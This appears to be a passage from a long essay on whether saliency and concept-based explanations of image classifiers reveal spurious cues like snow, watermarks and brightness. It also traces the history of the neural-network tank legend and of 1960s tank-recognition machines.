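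Another task in the same study is closer to ordinary practice because nobody had planted a flaw. The classifier, a standard network called ResNet-50 trained on the large photo collection ImageNet, often confused kit foxes with red foxes. None of the six methods helped the 241 participants predict its outputs. Geng and colleagues also found no benefit with foxes. The score with VisionLogic was 0.98 times the score without explanations, and the scores with ACE and CRAFT were lower still.

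Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows people where to look but not what to look for there. If a map highlights a fox's ears, people still don't know whether the classifier responds to their shape, size or colour. The researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that maps helped less when those regions were more alike. Snow and grass look very different, so in the husky task people needed to know little more than where to look.

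### When people are not told what to look for

Adebayo and colleagues directly tested whether it matters that people know the cue. They planted three cues (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a slight background blur) in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They counted a model as relying on a cue if adding it to other pictures switched the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time. They could therefore compare explanations of models known to be faulty with those of models known to be sound.

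They then asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. They told some participants about possible spurious cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, a ranking of the most influential training pictures, or only the model's predictions. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as stripes, that the user has to name and illustrate with examples.

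No method led to a clear rejection of the faulty models among people who hadn't been warned. Among those who had been warned, only TCAV did, with a median rating of 2. The paper concludes that explanations can confirm a visible cue if the user already suspects it, but are otherwise ineffective.

The ratings could support a milder conclusion. Unwarned participants gave the faulty models a median of 4 when they saw only predictions, but 3 when they saw any of the explanations. With the training-picture ranking, the median was 3 for sound models too, so that method just made people less enthusiastic about both. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the median was 4 for sound models and 3 for faulty ones. A one-point drop to the middle of the scale wouldn't stop a bad model from reaching users, but it suggests that some people noticed something.

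*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the negative verdict. It proposes a way to score how well any kind of explanation method detects unknown cues, and according to its subtitle, some "May be Effective" at this. But even if an explanation contains enough information to separate a faulty model from a sound one, a person may not be able to pick out that information, especially with only one model to look at.

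LIME itself did poorly in a test that its first author, Ribeiro, helped to run. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) used photographs of easily confused bird species. They assigned the labels at random, so the birds themselves carried no information about the label. Then they altered part of every picture in one class by blurring it, changing its brightness or hue, or adding noise or a watermark. A model could do better than chance only by using the alteration. Of 100 models, 70 scored above 95%, and for these a correct map should have put nearly all its weight on the region where the alterations could occur.

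None of the five methods, LIME included, did so consistently. SHAP, a relative of LIME, did best on average. It put 69% of its weight on regions that covered 40% of the picture, where a random map would have put 40%. The methods also detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, the same problem van Busschbach had with the husky. They did no better on cues that were hard to see, so they did not compensate for the limits of human eyesight.

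### Why snow is an easy case

Snow suits LIME because it fills its own patches of the picture. It is also visible and has a name, so people can recognise it when a map highlights it, and the evaluators in the original experiment could count the subjects who mentioned it. The background blur in Adebayo's study also filled a region, but people could hardly see it, and the maps and TCAV did not reliably indicate it even when the blur was known in advance.

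Overall brightness is harder for LIME to display, and a formula makes the difficulty exact. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, worked out the explanation that LIME approaches as the number of altered copies grows. For a linear model, one that multiplies each pixel value ξ<sub>*u*</sub> by a fixed weight λ<sub>*u*</sub> and adds up the results, the weight of patch *j* is

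β<sub>*j*</sub> = Σ<sub>*u* in patch *j*</sub> λ<sub>*u*</sub> (ξ<sub>*u*</sub> − ξ̄<sub>*u*</sub>)

where ξ̄<sub>*u*</sub> is the value that replaces the pixel when LIME hides the patch. An explanation therefore depends on the fill colour as well as on the model. By default, according to Garreau and Mardaoui, LIME's software fills a hidden patch with its own average colour.

Suppose that a tank detector's output is 1 minus the average brightness of the picture, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. In one photograph, the sky covers half the area and has brightness 0.4, the woods cover 40% with brightness 0.2, and a tank covers 10% with brightness 0.1. The detector outputs 0.71. The formula gives these weights for "tank":

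| Fill colour | Sky | Woods | Tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each patch's own average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| Medium grey (0.5) | +0.05 | +0.12 | +0.04 |
| White | +0.30 | +0.32 | +0.09 |

With the default fill, the explanation is blank, because replacing a patch with its own average never changes the average brightness of the picture. With black, it highlights nothing in favour of "tank". With grey, it ranks the woods highest, and with white, it highlights everything, the woods slightly more than the sky. Each of the four rows correctly shows what happens when patches take on that colour, but none would make a reader think of the weather, because the explanation can only highlight regions and brightness isn't in any one region.

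The fill colour matters for snow too. If LIME replaces an even patch of snow with its average colour, the patch stays white, and a classifier that responds to white areas may not react. Garreau and Mardaoui warn more generally that an important patch may get a weight near zero if the fill resembles the original. Ribeiro and colleagues filled the patches with grey, which suits snow well.

LIME's explanations also depend on how it divides the picture into patches. Garreau and Mardaoui also studied a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel in a certain shape is bright. If the shape lies within one patch, LIME correctly gives that patch a weight of 1 and the others 0. If the shape extends over *p* patches, each gets only about 1/2<sup>*p*−1</sup> (with black fill and nearly equal weights for all copies), so five patches would get about a sixteenth each. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on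 Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of dividing biological images and found that the regions LIME marked as relevant varied strongly with the method. Quick-Shift, the usual method, agreed least with the regions that people had marked. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that noise and partly hidden objects also disrupt the division into patches, and lets users draw their own. That may help a doctor who has a particular spot in mind, but a user who draws the patches has already decided what might matter.

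More altered copies would reduce the random variation that van Busschbach saw between runs. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME's weights stabilize as the number of copies grows, but the number their guarantee requires contains the factor e<sup>4/ν²</sup>, where ν controls how quickly copies lose weight as they differ more from the original. At the default ν of 0.25, that factor alone is about 6 × 10<sup>27</sup>. Their experiments with the default 1,000 copies came close to the predicted values, so the guarantee is far too pessimistic to serve as a practical rule for how many copies are enough. More copies would not help with the brightness detector, because its weights in the table are already exact.

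### Do the maps depend on what the model learned?

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether a map that highlights a suspicious object is evidence against the model. They trained networks on three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In one version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks.

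The networks trained on the first version used the watermark. Their score for ranking dogs above cats (the AUROC, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect) fell from 92 to 79 when the watermark was no longer associated with dogs. Yet all five explanation methods highlighted the watermark in all three kinds of network, giving its area roughly twice the average importance. The presence of a watermark in the test picture accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance, while whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training accounted for 2% or 3%. A simple edge-finding filter, which uses no information from any network, produced similar maps.

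Adebayo and colleagues had found the same kind of false alarm. For their dog photographs with a tag, they scored how closely each map matched an ideal map that marks only the tag, with 1 for a perfect match. Plain gradient maps scored 0.71 for the faulty model and 0.76 for a model that ignored the tag, so a user who relied on them would have suspected the wrong model.

The watermark's importance to Clark's networks was partly real. Networks that had never seen a watermark in training scored a few points lower on pictures that had one. But the networks trained on the uninformative watermark performed about equally well with and without it, and the maps still highlighted it. LIME may depend more on the model because it hides patches and records the effect, but the study did not test it.

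Clark and colleagues also tried a cue like the one in the tank story. They darkened half of the animal pictures in a collection and brightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on these scored 97 on pictures with the same pattern and 64 when brightness no longer went with the class, a much larger drop than the watermark caused. To test the methods fairly, the researchers separated lightness from colour in the data and measured how much importance each method gave to lightness as a whole. For four of the five methods, that importance depended mainly on the test picture's brightness and hardly at all on whether the network had learned the shortcut. Deconvolution, an older method, was a partial exception, because it gave lightness more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures only when the network had learned the shortcut.

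### Suspicion first, then a test

Defenders of explanation methods can accept most of this and reply that an explanation needs only to raise a suspicion, which a controlled test can then settle. In the original husky experiment, the classifier's outputs on 60 further photographs established that it relied on snow, and LIME's picture prompted people to suspect it. On this view, a false alarm takes an afternoon to rule out, and an unstable map is still useful if it points even once to something worth checking.

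*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) examines how a ResNet-50 tells Siberian huskies from Alaskan malamutes, two similar breeds. The husky components of its explanation included grass and the tops of human heads, which have nothing to do with a dog's breed and which nobody had planted. When the researchers pasted a person into sixty pictures, the average husky score fell from 0.377 to 0.265. It fell only to 0.342 when they inserted a blank patch instead. The blank patch is a necessary control because covering part of any picture may change the output. VisionLogic builds a similar check into its method by blurring pictures, but its developers concede that blurred pictures are unlike those the model was trained on, which may itself switch a feature off.

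*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies the approach to vision transformers, which have replaced older network designs in many current systems. For seven ImageNet classes, it traces predictions back through the network's internal features and finds a spurious feature for each class, such as graffiti for freight cars. Switching these features off made the model less dependent on the spurious cues and hardly affected its overall accuracy, which is good evidence that the features mattered. But earlier work had already reported the shortcuts in those seven classes, and the researchers started from pictures that contained them, so the study shows that the method can recover known shortcuts.

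The defenders' reply works well for false alarms but badly for misses. If a map wrongly suggests that a model uses a shortcut, a test can show that it doesn't. But nobody tests for a cue they haven't thought of, and a map that highlights the animal may persuade people to stop looking. Clark's results weaken the reply further. If a map marks a watermark whether or not the model uses it, the map only shows what is conspicuous in the picture, which people could list without the model. Zhou and colleagues recommend that before using a method on a real model, developers try it on models they have forced to rely on a known cue. This shows which kinds of cue the method can reveal. For example, a team that tried LIME on a brightness detector would learn that a model could be relying on the weather even when LIME gives no sign of it.

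*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) argues that inspecting explanations by eye doesn't scale, and finds spurious features automatically in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, with freight cars and hummingbirds as its examples. It counts a feature as spurious if the model relies on it to identify a class but the feature and the class rarely occur together in an "unbiased environment". A computer can make this comparison, so nobody has to search for suspicious-looking patches. But the comparison requires information about what normally occurs together, from a source that doesn't share the training set's bias. For the tank detector, that would have meant knowing that tanks are also out on sunny days.

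## Where does the tank story come from?

No one has found an account of the tank detector by anyone who worked on it. The only evidence is retellings, and the writer Gwern Branwen has collected about two dozen of them in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. The first printed version was already complete. Later retellings differ in the decade, army and landscape, and a few include details that show whom the teller was copying.

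### Before 1992

The earliest year anyone connects with the story is 1984. In October 2017, Chris Brew recalled hearing it then, "with pigeons instead of neural nets". If he remembered correctly, the story is seven years older than the earliest version with a checkable date, and it may have started as a story about animals. But he wrote this 33 years later, and Branwen doesn't report who told him the story or what the pigeons had learned.

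Two other people have reported similar stories from before 1991. One of Branwen's readers remembered a lecturer telling the tank story on a master's course in 1990. The reader also recalled reading about a system that was meant to distinguish Russian, European and American tanks but had learned to detect trees, because the American tanks stood in the open and the Russian ones in forests. On Reddit in 2015, a user called mantrap2 described US Army tests in the 1980s of missile target seekers that did very well in northern Germany but badly elsewhere, because they were responding to the trees. These may be memories of the tank story, of separate real failures, or of a mixture, and neither person named a document that would settle which.

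The earliest version of the story that anyone can date from a record is in a 1991 BBC documentary series about computers, in the fourth episode, on artificial intelligence. Branwen infers from this that Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher and well-known critic of AI research, was telling the story by then. The streaming service Plex's page for the episode, *The Thinking Machine*, lists Dreyfus as one of seven interviewees. Branwen dates the broadcast to 8 November and Plex to 7 December. The catalogue entry from ACMI, an Australian museum of film and television, *The Thinking machine*, gives only the year and calls the series "The dream machine". The episode first aired in the United States on 27 April 1992, according to TheTVDB's *The Thinking Machine* (2010).

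Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, also appears in the episode. The Boston broadcaster WGBH has published a transcript of his 1990 interview, and he doesn't mention tanks in it. The story would have fit his complaint that neural-network research consisted of anecdotes about successes. "Of course people don't publish what it won't do," he told the interviewer. The omission is only weak evidence that he didn't yet know the story, since interviewees mostly answer the questions they get.

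The story reached print in two places in 1992. One was the article *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992), which introduces it as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications". Connectionism is another name for neural-network research, and the article sets the story in the early days of the perceptron, a learning machine of the late 1950s and 1960s. The army photographs some woods without tanks, and then the same woods with tanks clearly sticking out from behind the trees. The trained network also succeeds on pictures that the researchers had kept out of training. To make sure, they take more pictures in the same woods, and the network fails completely. Finally someone notices that the training pictures without tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those with tanks on a sunny one. The network had learned to detect whether the woods had shadows.

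Dreyfus (1992) retells the story in *What Computers Still Can't Do* in nearly the same words but without the word "legend", so readers would take the story for a historical event. The book also adds two dramatic details: the army photographs the tanks "on a later day", which hints at the solution, and the researchers find that solution only after "some agonizing". Neither text cites a source.

Both texts appeared in the same year, and their dates don't show which passage the brothers wrote first (the book credits Stuart with a share in this part of its introduction). Dreyfus may have dropped the warning, but the brothers may just as well have added "legend" to the article after second thoughts. Branwen checked the original 1972 edition of the book and found that it doesn't contain the story. This is weak evidence about when Dreyfus heard it, because the passage is part of a discussion of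 neural networks that was new in the 1992 introduction.

### From a BBC programme to the *New York Times*

In April 1994 Royston Goodacre, Mark Neal and Douglas Kell told the story in a tutorial on neural networks for chemists. They give *Horizon*, the BBC's science series, as their source, saying the example came up there "some time ago". They may have been thinking of the 1991 documentary, since the tanks in their version also stand in sunshine, or *Horizon* may have told the story separately. A book by Hugh Cartwright repeated their passage almost word for word in 2000.

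In September 1994, Fernando Pereira, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, told the story in RISKS Digest, an online forum on the dangers of computing. Readers there were debating whether a bank could hide illegal discrimination inside a neural network. In Pereira's version, an American defence contractor builds the detector, and it fails on new images from the client. The pictures with tanks turn out to differ from the others in average intensity, and he doesn't mention the weather. He called the story "possibly apocryphal" and asked whether it had happened or was just "urban folklore". Branwen quotes the question but no answer.

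Most of the details people now remember first appear in Fraser's 1998 version. It is set in the 1980s and includes the 200 photographs, the vault for the held-out half, the mainframe computer and the Pentagon's independent test. None of these details is in the earlier texts that Branwen quotes, though some of those are only short extracts. Fraser added that whether the story had happened "doesn't really matter", because it illustrated the problem so well.

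In many versions from the next decade, the detector distinguishes friendly tanks from enemy ones. In a programming tutorial by Daniel Franklin and Philippe Crochat (2000), the US Army photographs Soviet tanks on a sunny day and American ones on a cloudy day. The USS Clueless blog post *Stardate 20011113.1448* (2001) puts the Warsaw Pact's tanks under an overcast sky, and someone discovers the error by analysing the network itself. A lecturer at Rice University in 2002 set the story in the 1991 Gulf War and put the network in charge of unmanned tanks. The network had learned from flattering photographs of friendly tanks under blue skies and blurred spy photographs of enemy ones, so on hazy days the tanks "started firing like crazy". In Gordon Rugg's introduction to statistics (2007), NATO's tanks are in sunny Arizona and the Warsaw Pact's are on the winter steppes, and the network fails in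 front of the military officers who were supposed to fund the next stage.

Other tellers changed the objects. In a 2006 essay, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles has the army trying to distinguish real tanks from plywood cutouts. On LUGNET, a forum for Lego enthusiasts, a poster signing as dbm contrasts tanks with cars and other vehicles. In that version, the photographers took the tank pictures in the morning and the rest in the afternoon, and the network told them apart by the colour of the sky.

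Yudkowsky's 2008 version returned to camouflaged tanks in a forest. He reused it in several later publications, and other people quoted it from him. Henderson and Rothe (2017) quoted it in *Picasso* to explain why they had built a tool that displays what an image classifier responds to. They conceded that the story might be apocryphal, but they tried their tool on a picture of a tank. Branwen notes that covering the treads affected the classifier more than covering the sky, which made little difference.

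Minsky told the story on camera in January 2011, in Web of Stories' *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research*. He began with a friend in Italy who had trained a perceptron to tell Bach's chorale scores from those of students at the local conservatory. Looking through the pages, Minsky noticed that one set had single whole notes in one corner, where the other usually had four quarter notes. The perceptron could therefore have separated Bach from the students using only that corner. His friend checked the data and told him he had guessed right.

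Minsky then told the tank story in much less detail. At "one of our research institutions" in the United States, a perceptron had learned to separate forest scenes with camouflaged tanks from scenes without them, and made no mistakes. A few hours later the researchers found that someone had developed the two rolls of film differently, so one set of pictures was slightly darker, and the perceptron was measuring the total amount of light.

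Minsky's first anecdote is more trustworthy than his tank story because he took part in the events and knew the protagonist. But he doesn't mention anyone covering the corner of the page and running the machine again, so his account doesn't establish that the perceptron used the shortcut, only that one was available. In the tank story, he names no institution, researcher or year, and he doesn't claim to have been present. Still, he knew the perceptron research of the 1960s well, and his is the most modest version of the story, with no field test and a mistake that lasts for an afternoon.

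Blay Whitby's *Artificial Intelligence* (2012) introduces the story as an "urban myth". In its version, the network responds to the angle of the shadows, because the army was on the range in the morning and the photographer came back after lunch to take the empty scenes. The researchers become suspicious when the network outputs "tank" for a picture in which a sand dune completely hides the tank. Five years later, the story appeared in Heather Murphy's *New York Times* article about a program that researchers said could infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Tomaso Poggio of MIT told Murphy what she called a "classic parable", in which an army program separates American tanks from Russian ones by brightness.

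The following table gives ten of these versions. A dash means that the teller didn't specify.

| Version | When | Who | What the pictures show | Cue learned | How the error comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | Early perceptron days | "The army" | Woods with and without tanks | Shadows | Researchers take more pictures |
| Goodacre and colleagues, 1994 | — | — | Forest with and without tanks | Weather | A new set of pictures |
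| Pereira in RISKS Digest, 1994 | — | US defence contractor | Scenes with and without tanks | Average intensity | Client supplies new images |
| Fraser, 1998 | 1980s | Pentagon | Trees with and without tanks | Colour of the sky | Pentagon commissions new photographs |
| Rice University lecture, 2002 | Gulf War | US military | Friendly and enemy tanks | Clear sky or blurred picture | Unmanned tanks fire at nothing or everything |
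| Hayles, 2006 | — | "The army" | Real and plywood tanks | Clouds | New pictures with both in one landscape |
| Rugg, 2007 | — | NATO researchers | NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks | Gloomy light | Demonstration for the military |
| Minsky in Web of Stories, 2011 | Perceptron era | US research institution | Forest with and without tanks | Darker film | Researchers find it within hours |
| Whitby, 2012 | — | A research team | Army range with and without tanks | Angle of shadows | "Tank" for a completely hidden tank |
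| Murphy, 2017 | — | US Army | American and Russian tanks | Brightness | Analysts realise later |

The failure tends to be more public in later versions of the story. In the 1992 version the researchers catch the error themselves, in 1994 the client catches it, in 1998 the Pentagon does, and by 2002 armed vehicles are shooting at nothing. Tellers also tend to move the events closer to their own time. In 2001 Ilachinski wrote that the army had done all this "recently". Minsky's version is the exception to both patterns. His researchers find the error in a few hours, and he keeps the story in the age of the perceptron.

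Tellers did not become more likely over time to warn that the story may be untrue. The 1992 article and the 1992 book already differ on this, and in every later decade some tellers called the story apocryphal or a myth while others reported it as fact.

### Sun, cloud and copying

The weather in each version of the story can help show who copied whom, much as shared copying errors help scholars group manuscripts. The story works equally well with the tanks in sunshine or under cloud, so two tellers who agree on this detail may well share a source.

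In the texts from before 1998 that specify the weather, the tanks are in sunshine. These texts are the article by the Dreyfus brothers, Hubert Dreyfus's book, the chemists' tutorial and a 1997 textbook by Vasant Dhar and Roger Stein. In Fraser's version the tanks are under cloudy skies, as they are in most later versions that contrast tanks with empty scenery, including those by Ilachinski (2001), Linda Null and Julia Lobur (2003), David Gerhard (2003), Yudkowsky (2008) and Dennis Polis (2012).

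Null and Lobur's version, in a textbook on computer organisation, has the clearest signs of copying. Like Fraser's, it has 100 photographs of each kind, half of them kept secret, and a suspicious Pentagon that asks for more tests. Fraser calls the military the "proud owner" of a machine that can tell whether it is sunny, and Null and Lobur call the government the "proud owner" of a network that can do the same. Fraser warned readers that the story might not be true, but Null and Lobur write that the US military conducted exactly such a project. The passage was still in their third edition.

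*The Future of Neural Networks* shares the mainframe, the trees and the 200 photographs with Fraser's version, but its tanks are in sunshine, as in versions older than Fraser's. The weather seems reversed only because Fraser's arrangement has become the familiar one.

Branwen suggests that Dreyfus's publications gave the story its standard form, and that careful writers later corrected their versions by going back to him. The weather in the different versions doesn't fit this well. Dreyfus probably did much to spread the story in the early 1990s, but after 1998 writers usually followed Fraser's web page or something derived from it. Branwen also suggests that the story grew out of a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin at a talk in the 1960s. The weather does fit this suggestion, since Fredkin remembered the tanks as being in the sunny picture.

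Versions that contrast friendly and enemy tanks may tend to show the enemy's in gloomy weather. The blog post of 2001, the Rice lecture, Rugg's book and the *New York Times* all do so, but Franklin and Crochat's tutorial shows them in sunshine. In Alexander Harrowell's 2017 version, about a network that looked for Soviet tanks in reconnaissance photographs, the tanks also appeared in good weather, because that was when the Red Army usually trained. With so few examples, the pattern could be chance. But it suits a Western audience's picture of the two sides, and one would expect that kind of change in a story that people retell from memory.

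Copying also makes the number of versions weaker evidence that the story is true. If five writers took it from Fraser, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his account, which was based only on hearsay.

### The searches

Yudkowsky had admitted that he couldn't find an original source, and readers of LessWrong, the online forum he founded, went looking for one. Thom Blake reported in 2011 that he had heard the story in a computer ethics class and at academic conferences but couldn't trace it. A user named pedanterrific proposed a set of military images from Fort Carson in Colorado, described in a November 1993 report, but conceded that it was almost certainly not the source. Another lead was a 1996 textbook, but its passage on tanks turned out to be about radar images. The 1992 article by the Dreyfus brothers, which the commenters also found, ruled out both candidates because it is older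 than either.

In the blog post *Detecting Tanks* (2015), the programmer Jeff Kaufman put these findings in order and compared the two Dreyfus texts. He gave three reasons for concluding that someone had probably made the story up. First, even the earliest sources called it a legend or possibly apocryphal, although he thought the events could have happened only five to ten years before 1992. Second, the story lets its audience feel cleverer than the experts of the day, and real experts would be less likely to make such a mistake. Third, many people must have worked on a project like this, yet nobody had come forward to correct the story.

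In October 2017 Kaufman withdrew part of this. A reader had sent him a 1964 paper by Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall on recognising tanks in aerial photographs, and he realised that work on the problem had begun much earlier than he had thought. This weakens his argument more than his short update suggests. If the events happened in the early 1960s, 30 years passed before the first printed version, which is long enough for people to forget the names in a true story and call it a "legend". It would also be less surprising that no member of the team had come forward. Kaufman's remark about flattery still holds, but it does more to explain why people repeat the story than where they got it.

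Branwen's search was the longest. After a first attempt failed, he and several others found no primary source for more than five years. He then collected every version he could find, traced the story back to the 1991 broadcast, and listed 13 questions on which the versions disagree, including whether the learner was a neural network. Any citations in these versions led only to recent sources such as Dreyfus. Branwen has kept adding to his essay, which cites work from as late as 2021, but it still contains no printed version from before 1992.

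The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm and failure involving AI, has an entry called "Image Classification of Battle Tanks". One of the reports attached to it is *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay arguing that the incident probably never happened.

### What the gaps can prove

Branwen writes in his summary that the story "probably never happened", but later calls it "definitely not real as usually told". The stronger wording is fair if "as usually told" means Fraser's version. The 1980s setting and the Pentagon's retest first appear in a text whose author had no source and didn't mind, so there is no reason to believe them. The missing citations are only indirect evidence about whether some laboratory once trained a machine on pictures of tanks and found that it had learned brightness.

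How much they count depends on how likely a real failure was to leave a trace. Let *s* be the probability that, if such a failure did happen, searchers would still have found no record of it. If it never happened, they would certainly have found none. By Bayes' rule, the search therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the event by *s*:

odds after the search = odds before the search × *s*

Suppose someone starts with even odds that the event happened. That probability falls to about 9% if *s* is 0.1, but only to about 41% if *s* is 0.7.

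The value of *s* depends on the version of the story. An expensive Pentagon project with an independent trial would normally produce contracts, reports and many witnesses, so *s* is low for Fraser's version and the failed search counts heavily against it. Minsky's version involves only a few researchers, two rolls of film and a brief embarrassment. Such episodes rarely reach print, as Minsky complained in 1990, and military secrecy would make any record harder to find. For his version *s* may be close to 1, in which case the failed search is almost no evidence either way.

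The contradictions between versions are weaker evidence that the tank story is a legend than they seem. Branwen compares the story with typical urban legends. It is funny and has a moral, it involves a respected institution, it spreads mainly by word of mouth, and its details are both very specific and inconsistent. But these features concern how people pass a story on, and a true story can have all of them. The husky experiment is a good test because its retellings can be compared with the original. Within about a year of its publication, one retelling had put the dogs on grass, and a later one moved the snow from the wolves to the huskies. Someone who had only the retellings might well have classed the husky classifier as folklore too, but unlike the tank story, it can be traced to a paper.

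Minsky gave another example in the interview that WGBH published. He had read that he once put a graduate student in charge of a computer-vision project. The project was real, he explained, and he did put a student in charge of it for a summer, but the student was a freshman, Gerald Sussman. Branwen discusses a similar legend, that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on AI claimed one graduate student could solve computer vision in a summer. He traces it to a distorted reading of the workshop's proposal, which asked for ten people and two months. Minsky's summer project looks like a closer match, so a legend may have a different origin from the one documented for it.

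The contradictions between versions prove that most of them are wrong about something. The same trial can't have taken place in the 1960s and during the Gulf War, and the cue can't have been both the afternoon shadows and the developing of the film. It is also unsafe to treat the details that many versions share as the historical core, because the tellers copied from one another. The best candidate for a core is the part that has changed least. In nearly every version, a machine learns from photographs of tanks and ends up using the light. But the story would lose its point without that part, so it would be just as likely to survive if someone had made it up.

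An early version of the story would be more useful than another retelling, especially if it included a name or place that somebody could check. Brew's pigeons are a reason to look in psychology as well as computing. The perceptron version may be traceable through work from the early 1960s, when several groups really did train machines on photographs of tanks.

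## What did the tank-recognition machines of the 1960s do?

Edward Fredkin, who worked on machine vision in the early 1960s, believed he had started the tank story. He explained why in an email to Yudkowsky on 26 February 2013, which Branwen reproduces in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. Fredkin wrote that about half a century earlier he had gone to a meeting in Los Angeles where someone gave a paper on training a "random net" to detect tanks in a picture. After the talk he stood up and said that the picture with the tanks was obviously from a sunny day, and the picture of the same field without them from a cloudy one. He suggested that the net had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

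Fredkin remembered making a suggestion, but he doesn't claim that anyone confirmed it or mention what the speaker replied. Branwen argues that Fredkin was well connected in a small field, so he would have heard of any proof and mentioned it in the email. That seems right, but Fredkin would also have had no proof to mention if nobody ever checked, and in that case his guess may have been correct.

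If Fredkin's memory is sound, the legend is based on a real machine, real pictures of tanks and a sensible objection from the audience. Several groups were then building machines to search aerial photographs. Fredkin's objection depends on what the machines did with brightness, which the groups' surviving papers show.

### The Philco project

The electronics manufacturer Philco-Ford is the best-known candidate. Work there in 1962 and 1963 led to the 1964 paper by Kanal and Randall that made Kaufman reconsider his argument. Kanal described the project in his 1991 foreword to a book on neural networks, and Branwen quotes the foreword at length.

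The network consisted of threshold units, which add up weighted inputs and output yes if the sum passes a set level. In Philco's design, each first-stage unit took its inputs from one patch of the photograph and responded to a feature there. Neighbouring patches overlapped. Two further levels of threshold units weighed the features and produced the decision. The team called this a two-layer network because they didn't count the input as a layer.

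Frank Rosenblatt, the psychologist who invented the perceptron, trained his machines by adjusting the weights after mistakes. Kanal knew of no procedure that reliably did this for several layers, and he called a paper on the subject by Rosenblatt and two colleagues "murky indeed". His team therefore used statistical methods to estimate the weights at each level from the examples. This does not prevent shortcuts. If sunshine separates the pictures with tanks from the pictures without, either method will give large weights to features that depend on sunshine.

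Philco's best protection against the network learning brightness was how the team processed the photographs. They applied a Laplacian, a filter that brings out edges and, according to a 1962 study by Harley, Bryan, Kanal and colleagues, "eliminates absolute brightness scale". They also reduced the pictures to pure black and white. Branwen therefore doubts that the network could have learned overall brightness. He adds that the photographs seem to have been taken from too low an altitude for clouds to show, and that the lighting looks similar throughout.

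In his summary, Branwen goes further and states that the researchers "correctly constructed" their training set to avoid the problem in the legend, but his evidence is weaker than that. He describes the lighting only as "possibly controlled", and he found the account of the Laplacian hard to follow. Removing brightness also doesn't remove all signs of the weather. In the version the Dreyfus brothers printed, the network learned whether the woods had shadows, and a filter of this kind would keep the edges of shadows. The similar lighting is therefore the more important of Branwen's two points, and it rests on his impression of the pictures.

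The number of images in the 1964 paper roughly matches the legend, but neither the paper nor Kanal's recollection mentions a failure, or a later test on new photographs that might have revealed one. Kanal wrote that the method "worked well enough in practice" that the Army agency paying for the project classified the final reports, and the team couldn't publish its results. The money promised for building the machine then went to a group that wanted to do the recognition with optical filters.

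Kanal was describing his own work nearly thirty years later. The Army's decision shows that somebody considered the results sensitive, but it does not show that the network recognised tanks, since a network with an undiscovered shortcut would also have looked successful.

### The Perceptron and the photo-interpreters

Fredkin's phrase "random net" fits Rosenblatt's machines better than Philco's, because Rosenblatt connected the light sensors to the next layer of units largely at random. His best-known machine, the Mark I Perceptron, also did some photo interpretation, in trials that Murray and his colleagues ran at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo with Navy funding (Murray, 1961, *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*).

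The machine's artificial retina had 400 sensors in a 20 × 20 grid, and each registered only light or dark. An ordinary aerial photograph projected onto it became what Murray called an "unintelligible hodgepodge of black spots", so his team traced objects from such photographs, filled in the outlines, and projected the silhouettes. In some tests a second projector added a pattern of lines or dots as clutter.

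| Trained to respond to | Correct responses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The letter X | 10 of 10 | 53 of 90 other letters |
| A ship | 20 of 24 with added clutter | 3 of 24 with clutter alone |
| An aircraft inside a protective embankment | 11 of 12 | 2 of 36 with the aircraft alone, the embankment alone or other structures |

These are modest results on very easy pictures, and they can't support the legend, because the tracing removed the weather along with everything else in the photograph. They do show that the machine distinguished shapes only loosely. After training on a circle, it found all 79 circles but also responded to 17 of 24 squares. Murray attributed this to the two figures looking alike. A circle and a square of similar size also cover similar areas, so the result doesn't show how much the machine relied on outline.

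The word "tank" in these papers can mean a storage tank. Murray trained the Perceptron on a "tank farm", a group of storage tanks, which he represented as a regular grid of dots. The machine recognised the full grid every time at the size used in training, and 40% of the time at the smallest size he tried.

The CIA became interested two years later. *Undercover Algorithm* (O'Connor, 2023) tells this part of the history from declassified documents. The agency's National Photographic Interpretation Center was getting more film from satellites and U-2 spy planes than its staff could examine, even with enormous amounts of overtime. In March 1963 its director, Arthur Lundahl, asked his head of research, John Cain, whether they wanted to support the Perceptron. Cain hoped such machines could take over the first look at photographs in which nothing had changed. The centre pursued the idea until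 1966, then turned to other systems. The Mark I went to the Smithsonian in 1967.

O'Connor writes that the Mark I's retina could detect differences in grey. Murray reported that it had no grey scale, and he is the better source because he used the machine. This matters for Fredkin's objection because a machine with a grey scale can measure how bright a picture is, while the Mark I could respond to a gloomy day only through the number of sensors that went dark.

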